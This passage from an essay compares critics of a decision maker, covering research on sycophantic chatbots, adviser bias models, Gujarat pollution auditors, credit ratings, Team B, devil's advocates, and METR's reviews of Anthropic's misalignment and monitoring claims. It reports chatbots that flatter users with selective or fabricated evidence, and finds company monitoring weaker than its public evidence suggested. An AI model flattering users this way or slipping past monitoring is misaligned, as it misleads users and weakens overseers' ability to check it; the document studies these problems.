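A critic forbidden to object stays silent about all 300 unsound plans and all 700 sound ones, so after its silence the risk is still 300 in 1,000. If the owner's assistant takes C4 ("treat these as settled") as a ban on questioning her values, its silence about C1 (family first in promotions) is no evidence about whether C1 is sound. The ban doesn't affect other subjects, so if the assistant is free to correct her salary budget and finds nothing wrong with it, that is still some evidence that the budget is right. This makes it tempting to treat the silence about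 C1 as evidence too, because a careful reply that corrects two dates and a job title looks like the work of an assistant that would have mentioned a bigger problem.

Real users don't know how often their assistant objects to sound plans and how often it objects to unsound ones. The owner wrote C4, but she has never measured its effect, and before she typed anything, an operator could have used a hidden prompt to stop the assistant from objecting about staffing. She might take its silence as approval, while the colleague who has waited six years might take it as a sign that the assistant was told not to object. *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation* (Richard Suen, 2025) shows that when people are uncertain and disagree about how biased a source is, their opinions can end up further apart after they receive the same information.

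Two recent papers study what happens when a rational user mistakes a sycophantic chatbot for an impartial one. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who updated their beliefs perfectly from the evidence they received. Each user started undecided between a true and a false claim, and said in every round which way they leaned. The chatbot then reported a piece of evidence. Sometimes it picked the evidence at random and reported it truthfully. Otherwise it reported whatever supported the user's stated view, even if it had to make something up. When the chatbot always supported the user's view, half of the users became at least 99% sure of the false claim within 100 rounds.

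The version closest to the friendly critic could choose which evidence to report, but all of it had to be true. It misled fewer users than the chatbot that made things up, but more than an impartial one. Far fewer users were misled when they knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to estimate how much, but Chandra and colleagues found that even these users did worse than with an impartial chatbot. When the evidence was selective but true, the harm to them was clear once at least 20% of the chatbot's replies were sycophantic. They detected fabrications more easily than omissions. Since these simulated users reason better than any real person, the result suggests that warning owners that their assistant may be going easy on them would help but not be enough.

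Batista and Griffiths (2026) reach a similar conclusion mathematically in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They also asked 557 participants to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6 while an AI model supplied further examples. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". With random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% of participants found it, compared with only 5.9% with an ordinary chatbot that had no instructions about which examples to give. A number puzzle is very different from a promotion, but the chatbot's examples were much less useful than random ones even though it was not told to be agreeable.

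### Advisers who want something different

The neutral and friendly critics both report honestly and differ only in what they think is worth objecting to. An adviser who wants a different decision than the owner does might slant the report. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of this problem in 1982. In this kind of game, as Rasmusen describes it, a sender knows a number *x* and wants the receiver to believe it is *x* + *k*, and the receiver knows the sender wants this.

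Suppose the risk of the owner's plan could be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and her adviser wants her to act as if it were 10 points lower than it is. If she believed the adviser's figures, the adviser would subtract 10. She knows this, so she adds 10 back, which gives the adviser a reason to subtract 20, and soon exact figures are meaningless. The most the adviser can credibly tell her is whether the risk is above or below 70. She then acts on the midpoint of that range, 35 for "below" and 85 for "above". If the risk is exactly 70, the adviser wants her to act on 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85. The adviser prefers 35 at any lower risk and 85 at any higher risk, and so has no reason to lie about which side of 70 the risk is on.

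If the two of them were more than 25 points apart, she could learn nothing from any message. If they wanted the same thing, the adviser could give her the exact figure. This precision is another argument for like-minded advisers. A leader may still prefer someone who knows more. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) studies a choice between an aligned adviser and one who is better informed but more biased. As the second adviser's bias grows, the leader may at first drop the aligned adviser, because that keeps the informed one truthful. The leader replaces the informed adviser only when the bias grows further.

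*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) gives a reason to choose an adviser who disagrees with the decision maker. The reason depends on how hard the adviser works, which the arguments above leave out. In the paper's model, the adviser wants the same outcome as the decision maker but has a different opinion about the facts. The adviser decides how much effort to put into looking for evidence and then whether to disclose what turns up, but can't fake evidence.

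For example, the owner wants to line up replacements for staff who will leave if her nephew gets the job. She expects 20 to leave and her adviser expects 30. Both would give a staff survey the same weight as their own prior opinion. If the survey pointed to 28, the owner's estimate would become 24 and the adviser's 29, so they would be 5 apart instead of 10. In the model the cost of a wrong decision grows with the square of the error. In the adviser's eyes, then, this part of the cost falls from 100 to 25 once the owner has seen the survey. In general, the adviser's gain from evidence that both sides will see is

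(reduction in uncertainty) + *μ*² − *B*²

where *μ* is the initial difference of opinion and *B* is what remains of it after the evidence. A like-minded adviser gets only the first part. One who disagrees also expects the evidence to bring the owner round, and so looks harder for it.

The drawback is that the adviser may hide evidence. If the survey pointed to 12, showing it would bring the owner's estimate down to 16, while the adviser would now think 21 was right. The adviser would rather say nothing and leave her near 20. The owner can anticipate this, so when the adviser reports nothing, she suspects hidden good news and plans for slightly fewer than 20 departures. Che and Kartik call this the "prejudicial effect", and it gives the adviser another reason to find evidence worth showing.

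They prove that a like-minded adviser is best if the adviser's effort is fixed, but that if the adviser chooses how hard to work, the decision maker does better with one who disagrees at least slightly. A small disagreement makes the adviser work noticeably harder while hiding very little. The benefit also depends on the decision maker keeping the decision for herself, since an adviser who gets to decide no longer has anyone to persuade.

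A difference in values alone doesn't give an adviser the same reason to gather evidence as a difference in beliefs. Someone who thinks C3 (family-led firms do better) is false expects the figures to change the owner's mind, and so has a reason to find them. Someone who accepts C3 but cares more than the owner does about equal treatment has no such expectation, because no survey will show her that equality matters. In the model, an adviser who differs slightly in preferences alone may be no better than a like-minded one. Evidence-gathering increases most when the adviser has different values and also believes that the facts will support those values.

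The theory transfers only partly to AI assistants. A language model has no career to advance by winning the argument, and telling it to disagree doesn't give it the motive that the proof relies on. But the effort it puts into a question does vary, for instance in how many searches it runs and what it searches for. An assistant that starts from the view that C3 is false has more obvious places to look for problems than one that starts from the opposite view. Experiments are needed to find out whether it also looks harder.

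### Whom people choose

Wanting a like-minded critic can be rational, but people don't necessarily want one for the right reasons. In *How do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?*, Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2021) gave participants an abstract guessing task and a choice between two sources with opposite biases. The source that leaned towards what participants already believed was more useful in some rounds and less useful in others. People often chose the worse source, and Charness and colleagues report that they most commonly did so because they were seeking confirmation. A smaller group sought contradiction whether or not it helped. Montanari and Nunnari (2023) found that people tended to consult the more reliable of two sources even when their prior beliefs made the other one more informative. The owner who has promised her sister the job would make that mistake if she asked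 the neutral critic because it catches more unsound plans.

When people can choose between politically slanted AI models, most choose the one on their own side. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) offered 293 Americans two fact-checking chatbots. The left-leaning bot drew on outlets such as The Guardian and MSNBC, and the right-leaning one on outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning bot, and among conservatives, 64.2% chose the right-leaning one. But 75.4% of moderates also chose the left-leaning bot, so politics can't fully explain its popularity with liberals. Compared with moderates, conservatives were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose the right-leaning bot, and liberals about 13 points less likely.

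Choosing a bot from their own political side didn't stop people from accepting corrections. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, before and after checking them with the bot they had chosen. When it correctly called a headline true, trust rose by 1.09 points on average, and when it correctly called one false, trust fell by 0.85. In a separate study, 412 people used both bots in turn, and the bot from the other side also raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones. It was less effective at raising trust in true headlines that favoured the other party.

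This is encouraging, but the participants chose only part of their critic. The researchers made both bots begin with a verdict and told them to cite outside fact-checkers such as Snopes where possible, which helped the bots get the verdicts right. The bots were correct about 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the bot and the type of headline. When a chosen bot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by 1.02 points, almost as much as it rose after a correct verdict. People followed their bot whether it was right or wrong, so how accurately they judged headlines depended heavily on the parts of the bot they hadn't chosen. The researchers didn't test what happens when users can also remove the outside fact-checkers.

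People select assistants for agreeableness as well as politics. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled assistants. One affirmed whatever they thought, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. After three exchanges with each, 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic one, where chance would predict a third. They tended to explain that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose the other assistants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice, and those who picked the challenging assistant more often called its advice objective. Many of these users, then, were choosing a pleasant conversation rather than mistaking agreement for good criticism. That is a reasonable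 thing to want, but choosing an assistant this way does little to make its objections or silences informative.

Nearly half of the participants chose one of the other two, and a preference formed over three exchanges may not last. Users also seem to want only a limited amount of agreement, since Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that users did not want more sycophancy than a standard model already gave them.

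Some people think an assistant that agrees with them is better at its job. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people in the UK spent a few minutes discussing a topic, such as space exploration or higher taxes on the rich, with an assistant randomly assigned to argue for or against it. Participants rated assistants that shared their opinion as more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive. *Mutual Admiration Clubs* (Wing Suen, 2008) offers an explanation from economic theory. People use their own beliefs to judge who is well informed, so those who share their beliefs seem to know more.

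Yet participants changed their opinions more after talking to an assistant that disagreed with them. If the owner chose her critic by how persuasive it seemed, she would tend to pick the one less likely to change her mind. The size of the difference is uncertain because opinion questionnaires are noisy. People who give an unusually strong answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time, which in this study would look like movement towards an opposing assistant. Eder and colleagues had no group that answered the questions twice without a conversation in between, so they can't separate this effect from the assistant's influence. A change of opinion also isn't necessarily an improvement.

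An agreeable assistant could also make users less interested in their other critics. In their longest study, Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. All but a control group had 12 conversations with an assistant about personal matters, many involving a possibly unwise choice, such as ending a friendship. By the end, people with the sycophantic assistant were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as they were to ask close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral assistant (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). But they spent just as much time with other people and were no less intellectually humble.

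These effects are small, and the assistants ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. But a shorter experiment in the same paper is consistent with them. After one conversation with a sycophantic assistant, people felt more strongly that they had already talked their situation through enough, and expected that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them. This could lead the owner to skip the conversation in which her sister or colleague would have objected. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that letting users choose between styles is unlikely to solve the problem, and that most of the work will have to go into changing the models.

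## Auditors and red teams that depend on those they examine

Someone who chooses a critic usually keeps some power over it. The owner of the family firm can limit what her assistant comments on, throw away a reply and ask for another, or keep its answers private. Factories, companies and governments have similar powers over many of the people who check them, and researchers have measured how some of these powers affect the results.

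*Independence* is a critic's freedom from the criticised party's power over five things:

- Selection: who becomes the critic.
- Pay: how much the critic earns, and from whom.
- Scope: which questions the critic may ask and what evidence the critic sees.
- Dismissal: whether the critic can stay on after an unwelcome finding.
- Audience: who hears the result.

A critic can have some of these freedoms without the others. For example, a company may pay its internal auditors but let them report their findings directly to the board. *Capture* happens when a critic drifts towards the interests of those it examines. Dependence makes capture more likely, though some dependent critics stay honest. A critic who has all five freedoms can still drift through friendship or a shared outlook.

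### An experiment with pollution auditors

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

The plants therefore controlled selection and pay, and they could effectively dismiss an auditor by hiring a different one the next year. But they didn't control the scope or the audience, because the regulations fixed what auditors had to measure and the regulator received the reports. The rules also barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their licence.

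Regulators, auditors and plants all told researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants that reported a price paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits. They randomly placed about half of the plants under new rules for two years:

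1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditor's readings in unannounced visits, called backchecks, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

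Near the end, the colleges also backchecked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the plants' auditors. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with a second measurement in both groups.

Under the old rules, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For fine particles from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 93% of plants as compliant, but 59% of the backchecks were over the limit. The false figures also tended to be just below the limit. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the permitted level, compared with only 19% in the backchecks. A plant that reports narrow compliance probably attracts less attention than one that reports almost no pollution.

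The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but didn't end them. 39% of the particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of backchecks. Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 in the second year, worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules than at a plant under the old ones. The same firms reported differently depending on who had chosen them, who paid them and whether anyone would check, so the improvement didn't come from better auditors joining the new scheme.

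Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Part of the average effect came from a few plants under the old rules with extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11. The researchers think the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had a record of violations.

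### Why the four parts belong together

The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all four. Testing them separately would have meant splitting the 473 plants into groups too small to give useful results.

The changes also depend on each other, so even a much larger study might not find a separate effect for each one. Suppose the regulator had introduced only some of them:

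- With random assignment but no guaranteed fee, an auditor might not earn enough to take the samples.
- With a generous fee but no backchecks, a plant could bribe the auditor to report a lower figure.
- With backchecks but no random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor get hired again.
- With a central pool but no random assignment, plants would still shop around for a friendly auditor.

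Reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own. But this compares one year with another rather than randomly chosen groups, so another change at the same time could have caused the rise.

Under the old system, too, the plants didn't control scope or audience, yet the audits were still mostly unreliable. Freeing a critic from one or two of the five powers may achieve little if those being examined can still use the others to reward a false report. The new system also combined independence with backchecks and accuracy pay, which gave auditors a reason to get the answer right. Independence alone doesn't provide that reason, since an auditor with a guaranteed fee and no one checking could skip the inspection.

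### Bias without bribery

Many of the Gujarat auditors must have known that their figures were false. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002), in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, are more worried about auditors who mean to be honest. Accounting leaves a lot to judgement, such as how many unpaid invoices a company will collect. People who would benefit from one answer tend to find the evidence for it more convincing, without noticing.

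In one of their experiments, volunteers read about a fictional company up for sale. Each played the buyer, the seller or an auditor for one side, and everyone had the same information. The auditors later gave a private estimate of the company's value, and earned a reward if it was close to the value impartial experts had set. Slanting this estimate could only lose them money, but the sellers' auditors still valued the company more highly than the buyers' auditors. They had apparently come to believe the valuation that suited their client.

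In another study, 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous accounting cases. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to approve its accounts than those who imagined working for another company that did business with it. A few lines describing a role were enough to shift their judgement, even though they had no real client or fee.

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock et al., 2006) describes how this bias can grow over the years, a process it calls *moral seduction*. An auditor accepts a slightly generous figure one year. The next year's figure looks reasonable beside it, and objecting would mean admitting that last year's approval was a mistake. The auditor never has to make a deliberate choice about whether to be corrupt, because no single step feels like corruption.

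If this is right, threatening auditors with punishment will have limited effect, because a threat can only deter people from something they know they are doing. The Gujarat results are more hopeful. Duflo and colleagues saw their experiment partly as a test of whether auditors' ties to clients would still distort their reports under rules that rewarded accuracy, and most of the false reporting disappeared. But those auditors had a number to measure, and many of them had probably been making it up. The experiment doesn't show that the same rules would work when the auditor has to make a judgement and sincerely believes the convenient answer.

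Credit rating agencies make this kind of judgement when they estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. The largest agencies are paid by the borrowers they rate. Duflo and colleagues cite two 2011 studies of how this affects ratings. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that assigned them, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

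The two agencies might also have used different methods, which would explain some of the difference. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, avoid part of this problem by studying a change within one agency. In the early 1970s Moody's charged issuers while Standard & Poor's still charged investors, and Moody's rated the same bonds more highly. When Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose, which closed the gap. The increase was concentrated among bonds that were of lower quality or likely to bring in higher fees.

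Borrowers can also distort ratings without influencing any individual rater. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, model honest agencies that make random errors. If a borrower can collect several ratings and publish only the best, the published ratings will be too high on average.

### Red teams and who sets the question

A *red team* is a group an organisation asks to challenge its plans or assumptions. Its members are often employees, and even outsiders usually work on a question someone else set. Two examples from intelligence work show what can go wrong when the question has no measurable answer.

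In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let three panels of outsiders challenge the agency's estimates of Soviet military power. A presidential advisory board had pushed for the exercise. One panel studied air defence and another missile accuracy. The third, which people usually mean by "Team B", studied Soviet leaders' aims and was led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes.

This panel was independent of the analysts it criticised in most respects. The analysts hadn't chosen its members, couldn't dismiss them, and had to give them classified evidence. But the panel's report acknowledged that the organisers had deliberately picked people known for taking a gloomier view of the Soviet threat than the official consensus. The report concluded that the CIA had wrongly assumed Soviet leaders thought like Americans, and that those leaders were seeking superiority and preparing to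 win a nuclear war if one came.

Critics think the choice of members decided the result. A Senate committee later found that the panel reflected only one segment of opinion. *Team B* (Cahn, 1993) lists predictions that turned out to be wrong. For example, the panel expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had fewer than half that number. When the panel found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, it suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one that nobody had noticed. Reasoning like this makes a belief very hard to test, because finding the system and failing to find it both count as support.

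Pipes defended the exercise as a way to put the strongest case for a reading of the evidence that the official estimates neglected, which a balanced panel would have reduced to another compromise. That is a reasonable aim, and the panel may well have been right that some analysts projected American thinking onto the Soviets. But the president learned almost nothing from the panel's agreement with its members' earlier views, since anyone could have predicted it, so its arguments had to be judged on their merits. An independent critic can have strong preconceptions too, and replacing a friendly critic with a hostile one may only replace one set of assumptions with another.

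In October 1973 Israel's military intelligence service failed to foresee the attack by Egypt and Syria, largely because senior analysts held on to a theory that Egypt wouldn't go to war until it had better long-range weapons. The service later set up a small internal unit to argue against its assessments. Kuperwasser (2007), a former head of the service's research division, describes the unit in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*. Experienced officers write papers that challenge the analysts' conclusions, and can also raise dangers that nobody has asked about. Their papers go to the director of military intelligence and the main decision makers.

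The service still selects and pays these officers, so they are less independent than Team B in those two respects. But they have a wide scope, and the analysts they criticise can't stop the officers' papers from reaching top decision-makers. The officers are also expected to disagree whatever they think, which raises a separate question about how seriously others take them. It is hard to judge how well the arrangement works, because successful warnings attract less attention than failures. The unit didn't prevent Israel from being surprised again in October 2023.

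Official guidance asks red teams to be both independent of the people they examine and close to them. In *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*, the US Defense Science Board (2003) warned that a red team can fail because the bureaucracy captures it, because it is too far from decision makers to matter, or because it has too little contact with the people whose plan it is attacking. It added that a team can lose leaders' confidence by leaking its findings. Press reports about Team B appeared before the end of 1976, so the exercise became a public campaign as well as a private challenge. A red team therefore needs some trust from the people it examines, which gives them some power over it.

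### A reviewer that relies on the company's evidence

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has a similar problem with Anthropic. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote a report on the risks from its own models, including the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the section on misalignment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

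METR reviewed only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but did not change its conclusions.

In their review, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

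So a reviewer can publish serious criticism even when the company could have stopped it. METR (2026) had already found in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support one of its conclusions, and expected Anthropic to revise the text. But even if a company never uses its veto, readers can't tell from a published review whether the company would have allowed a harsher one.

The limit on evidence may be a bigger problem than the veto. Reviewers who have only a company's report can show that its conclusions don't follow from its evidence. This is close to internal criticism, since the company supplied the premises. But these reviewers are much less likely to discover an incident that the company left out or never noticed. The reviewers in October learned about the monitoring problems because Anthropic had put the examples in its private version.

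METR's other work for Anthropic has varied in scope and audience. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers saw drafts and other material from the company, and both sides revised their documents during the review. For the Claude Opus 5.5 model, METR (2026) worked under an unpaid agreement and ran tests over ten business days. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR said the work was not meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with its own policies.

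Anthropic changed its terms for independent evaluators in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that there are six evaluators and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

In November METR published two documents after a high-access assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could still redact non-public information, and that it removed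 most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster.

The reviewers therefore saw far more than before, but outsiders could check less of the evidence behind the conclusions. Under these terms METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. That is an improvement for readers, who might otherwise take a gap in the evidence to mean there was nothing to report.

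Some critics think the arrangement is too weak. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth money, and that its staff of about 35 is far too small to watch a company with thousands of employees. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time, whereas a bank can't opt out of its regulator.

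The essay is a polemic from before Anthropic announced the new terms, and METR's published disagreements count against the essay's claim that the check is meaningless. But the objection about dismissal still stands, because removing a veto over publication doesn't give a reviewer the right to stay.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) questions for a different reason whether this work should be called auditing. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. In Gujarat, a second team could backcheck a reading by visiting the same chimney with the same equipment and comparing the result with a legal limit. Even a completely independent AI evaluator may have no equivalent check.

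### Comparing an assistant with an auditor

A user has some of the powers that the Gujarat plants and Anthropic had, and can use some of them much more easily.

| Power | Plant under Gujarat's old rules | Anthropic in METR's October review | Owner with her assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection | Hired the auditor | Agreed to METR as the reviewer | Picks the product, but the provider makes the model |
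| Pay | Paid the auditor | Paid no cash, since METR refuses it from AI companies | May pay the provider, but the assistant earns nothing |
| Scope | Couldn't change the list of pollutants | Supplied all the evidence | Writes C4 and decides what to mention, though an operator may add limits |
| Dismissal | Could hire another auditor the next year | Could stop working with METR | Can rewrite, regenerate or drop it within seconds |
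| Audience | Couldn't stop reports going to the regulator | Could veto or redact the review | Usually reads the reply alone |

The comparison with auditors is weakest on pay. An assistant doesn't need income or a reputation for leniency, so it lacks the auditor's reason to please a client. Its provider does have a reason, because it wants to keep users, and that interest can influence the assistant through training, as it did when OpenAI trained on users' thumbs-up ratings. Any resulting bias is in the model before a conversation starts. The Gujarat firms could start reporting honestly as soon as the rules changed. Telling an assistant that nobody will punish it for disagreeing may have much less effect, because it wasn't agreeing out of fear of losing a client.

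The experiments on unconscious bias are a closer match in one way, since an auditor can slant an answer without intending to. But auditors in those studies took on a client's interests because of their role, whereas a model's habits come from its training and the text it is given. Similar results don't show that the causes are the same, and we can't use the evidence about auditors to estimate how strong the effect is in a model.

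**Scope** is a much better match. Like METR's reviewers in October, the assistant works from material that the criticised party supplied. It can notice that C1 (family first) and C2 (the ablest candidate) conflict, but it can't know that the owner has left out a formal complaint about her nephew. It may be able to ask her, or search the firm's files if she has given it access, but she can refuse to answer, and C4 may discourage it from asking.

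The critic's work is also hard to check when it concerns her values. Someone else can check the figures behind an objection to C3 (family-led firms do better), as they could a pollution reading, but nobody can check an objection to C1 that way. Team B had this problem when it studied Soviet aims. A critic of C1 that is free of the owner's influence may instead bring in the provider's moral views.

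**Dismissal** is where an assistant is most exposed. A Gujarat plant had to wait until the next audit to find a friendlier auditor. The owner can press a button. Take the invented neutral critic from earlier, which objects to 80% of unsound plans and 20% of sound ones, and suppose again that 30% of plans like hers are unsound. She asks for up to five replies and stops at the first one without an objection. If the replies vary independently, an unsound plan fails to get past the critic only when all five replies object:

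0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

So about 67% of unsound plans get a reply with no objection, as do almost all sound ones. Out of 1,000 plans, about 202 unsound and 700 sound ones would pass, so 22% of the approved plans would be unsound, compared with 10% after a single reply without an objection. Regenerating makes the neutral critic about as uninformative as the friendly one, whose replies without an objection left a 23% risk, even though the assistant is no less honest. Real replies from one model are likely to be more similar than this calculation assumes, so a strong objection would often come back and regenerating would be a less effective way to avoid it.

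**Audience** matters most in deciding whether the owner should have these powers at all. An audit mainly serves third parties. A polluting plant gained from a false report while the people living nearby breathed the smoke, so there was a strong case for taking away the plant's choice of auditor. Criticism of a user's values mainly serves the user. An owner who silences her assistant loses her own chance to reconsider them. We also let people choose their own lawyers and friends instead of assigning them at random.

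But her decision also affects her colleague, who has no say in how the assistant works. She may also share the reply. Suppose her first four replies object to the promotion and the fifth doesn't. On the same assumptions, the chance that the plan is unsound, given all five replies, is about 96%. She sends her sister only the fifth and says she has checked the plan with AI. Her sister, who doesn't know about the other four, would put that chance at about 10%.

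## Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

The owner of the family firm could reverse C4, which tells her assistant to treat her values as settled, and write "challenge me on every staffing decision" instead. The assistant would then be a *devil's advocate*, someone assigned to argue against a view regardless of what they believe. This is far easier to arrange than a red team, but it may be a poor substitute for *authentic dissent*, which is disagreement by someone who holds the opposing view.

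The term "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church, which in 1587 began appointing someone to argue against each candidate for sainthood. It dropped the traditional post in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens to make the case against her. Unlike someone appointed to oppose every candidate, Hitchens already held the view he was asked to argue, and had called her a fraud.

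### Two experiments with scripted arguments

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, led two experiments on this difference, both published in 2001. She describes them in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In one experiment, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from eight bands that ran from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Everyone began below $150,000, as the researchers had expected from earlier tests of the case.

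The messages on each person's screen came from a script. Two of the other members appeared to agree with the participant. The remaining member, B, either agreed too or argued for a high award. Some participants thought B believed in the high award, and others thought the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were the same in both versions.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted them, separated people's own ideas from paraphrases of what they had read, and noted which side each thought favoured. People who had faced a sincere dissenter had the most ideas of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting their original position. Nemeth concludes that this second group were convincing themselves they had been right.

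Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, looked at solutions as well as thoughts. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the researchers typed objections from a script. The accomplice appeared as one of the following:

- a sincere dissenter
- a devil's advocate whose own opinion nobody knew
- a devil's advocate who was known to disagree with the assigned position
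- a devil's advocate who was known to agree with it

Afterwards, each participant suggested as many solutions as they could. People who had heard the sincere dissenter gave more and better solutions than people who had heard any of the devil's advocates. What the group knew about the advocate's own opinion made no difference.

The most revealing case is the devil's advocate who agreed with the position she was assigned. She held the same belief as the sincere dissenter and typed the same words, and everyone knew what she believed. The only difference was that the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. So an assistant that really disagreed with its owner might still have less effect if the owner had ordered it to disagree.

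Neither experiment shows that sincere dissent leads to better decisions, because there is no correct amount of compensation for pain and suffering, and a person can think about both sides and still choose badly. The finding about thoughts compares devil's advocates with sincere dissenters, so it doesn't show that an advocate is worse than no critic. But balanced thinking is reasonable to measure if the owner wants to re-examine C1 (family first in promotions), which can't be checked against a correct answer either.

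### Evidence in favour of assigned dissent

Other researchers have found that devil's advocates help. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier studies found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who didn't. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, compared the technique with an approach based on expert advice and with *dialectical inquiry*, where the critic must also propose an alternative. Groups with a devil's advocate considered more solutions to a case problem and recommended a better one. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. The devil's advocate groups worked from better assumptions than the dialectical inquiry groups, but took longer to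 produce a plan.

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) compared real disagreement with assigned disagreement among 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members already favoured the same option, while in others they disagreed. Some groups of each kind had a devil's advocate. The researchers measured how far each group favoured information that supported its preferred option. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. Confidence explained part of the result, which suggests that a real opponent makes people less sure of themselves and so more willing to look at evidence against their preferred option.

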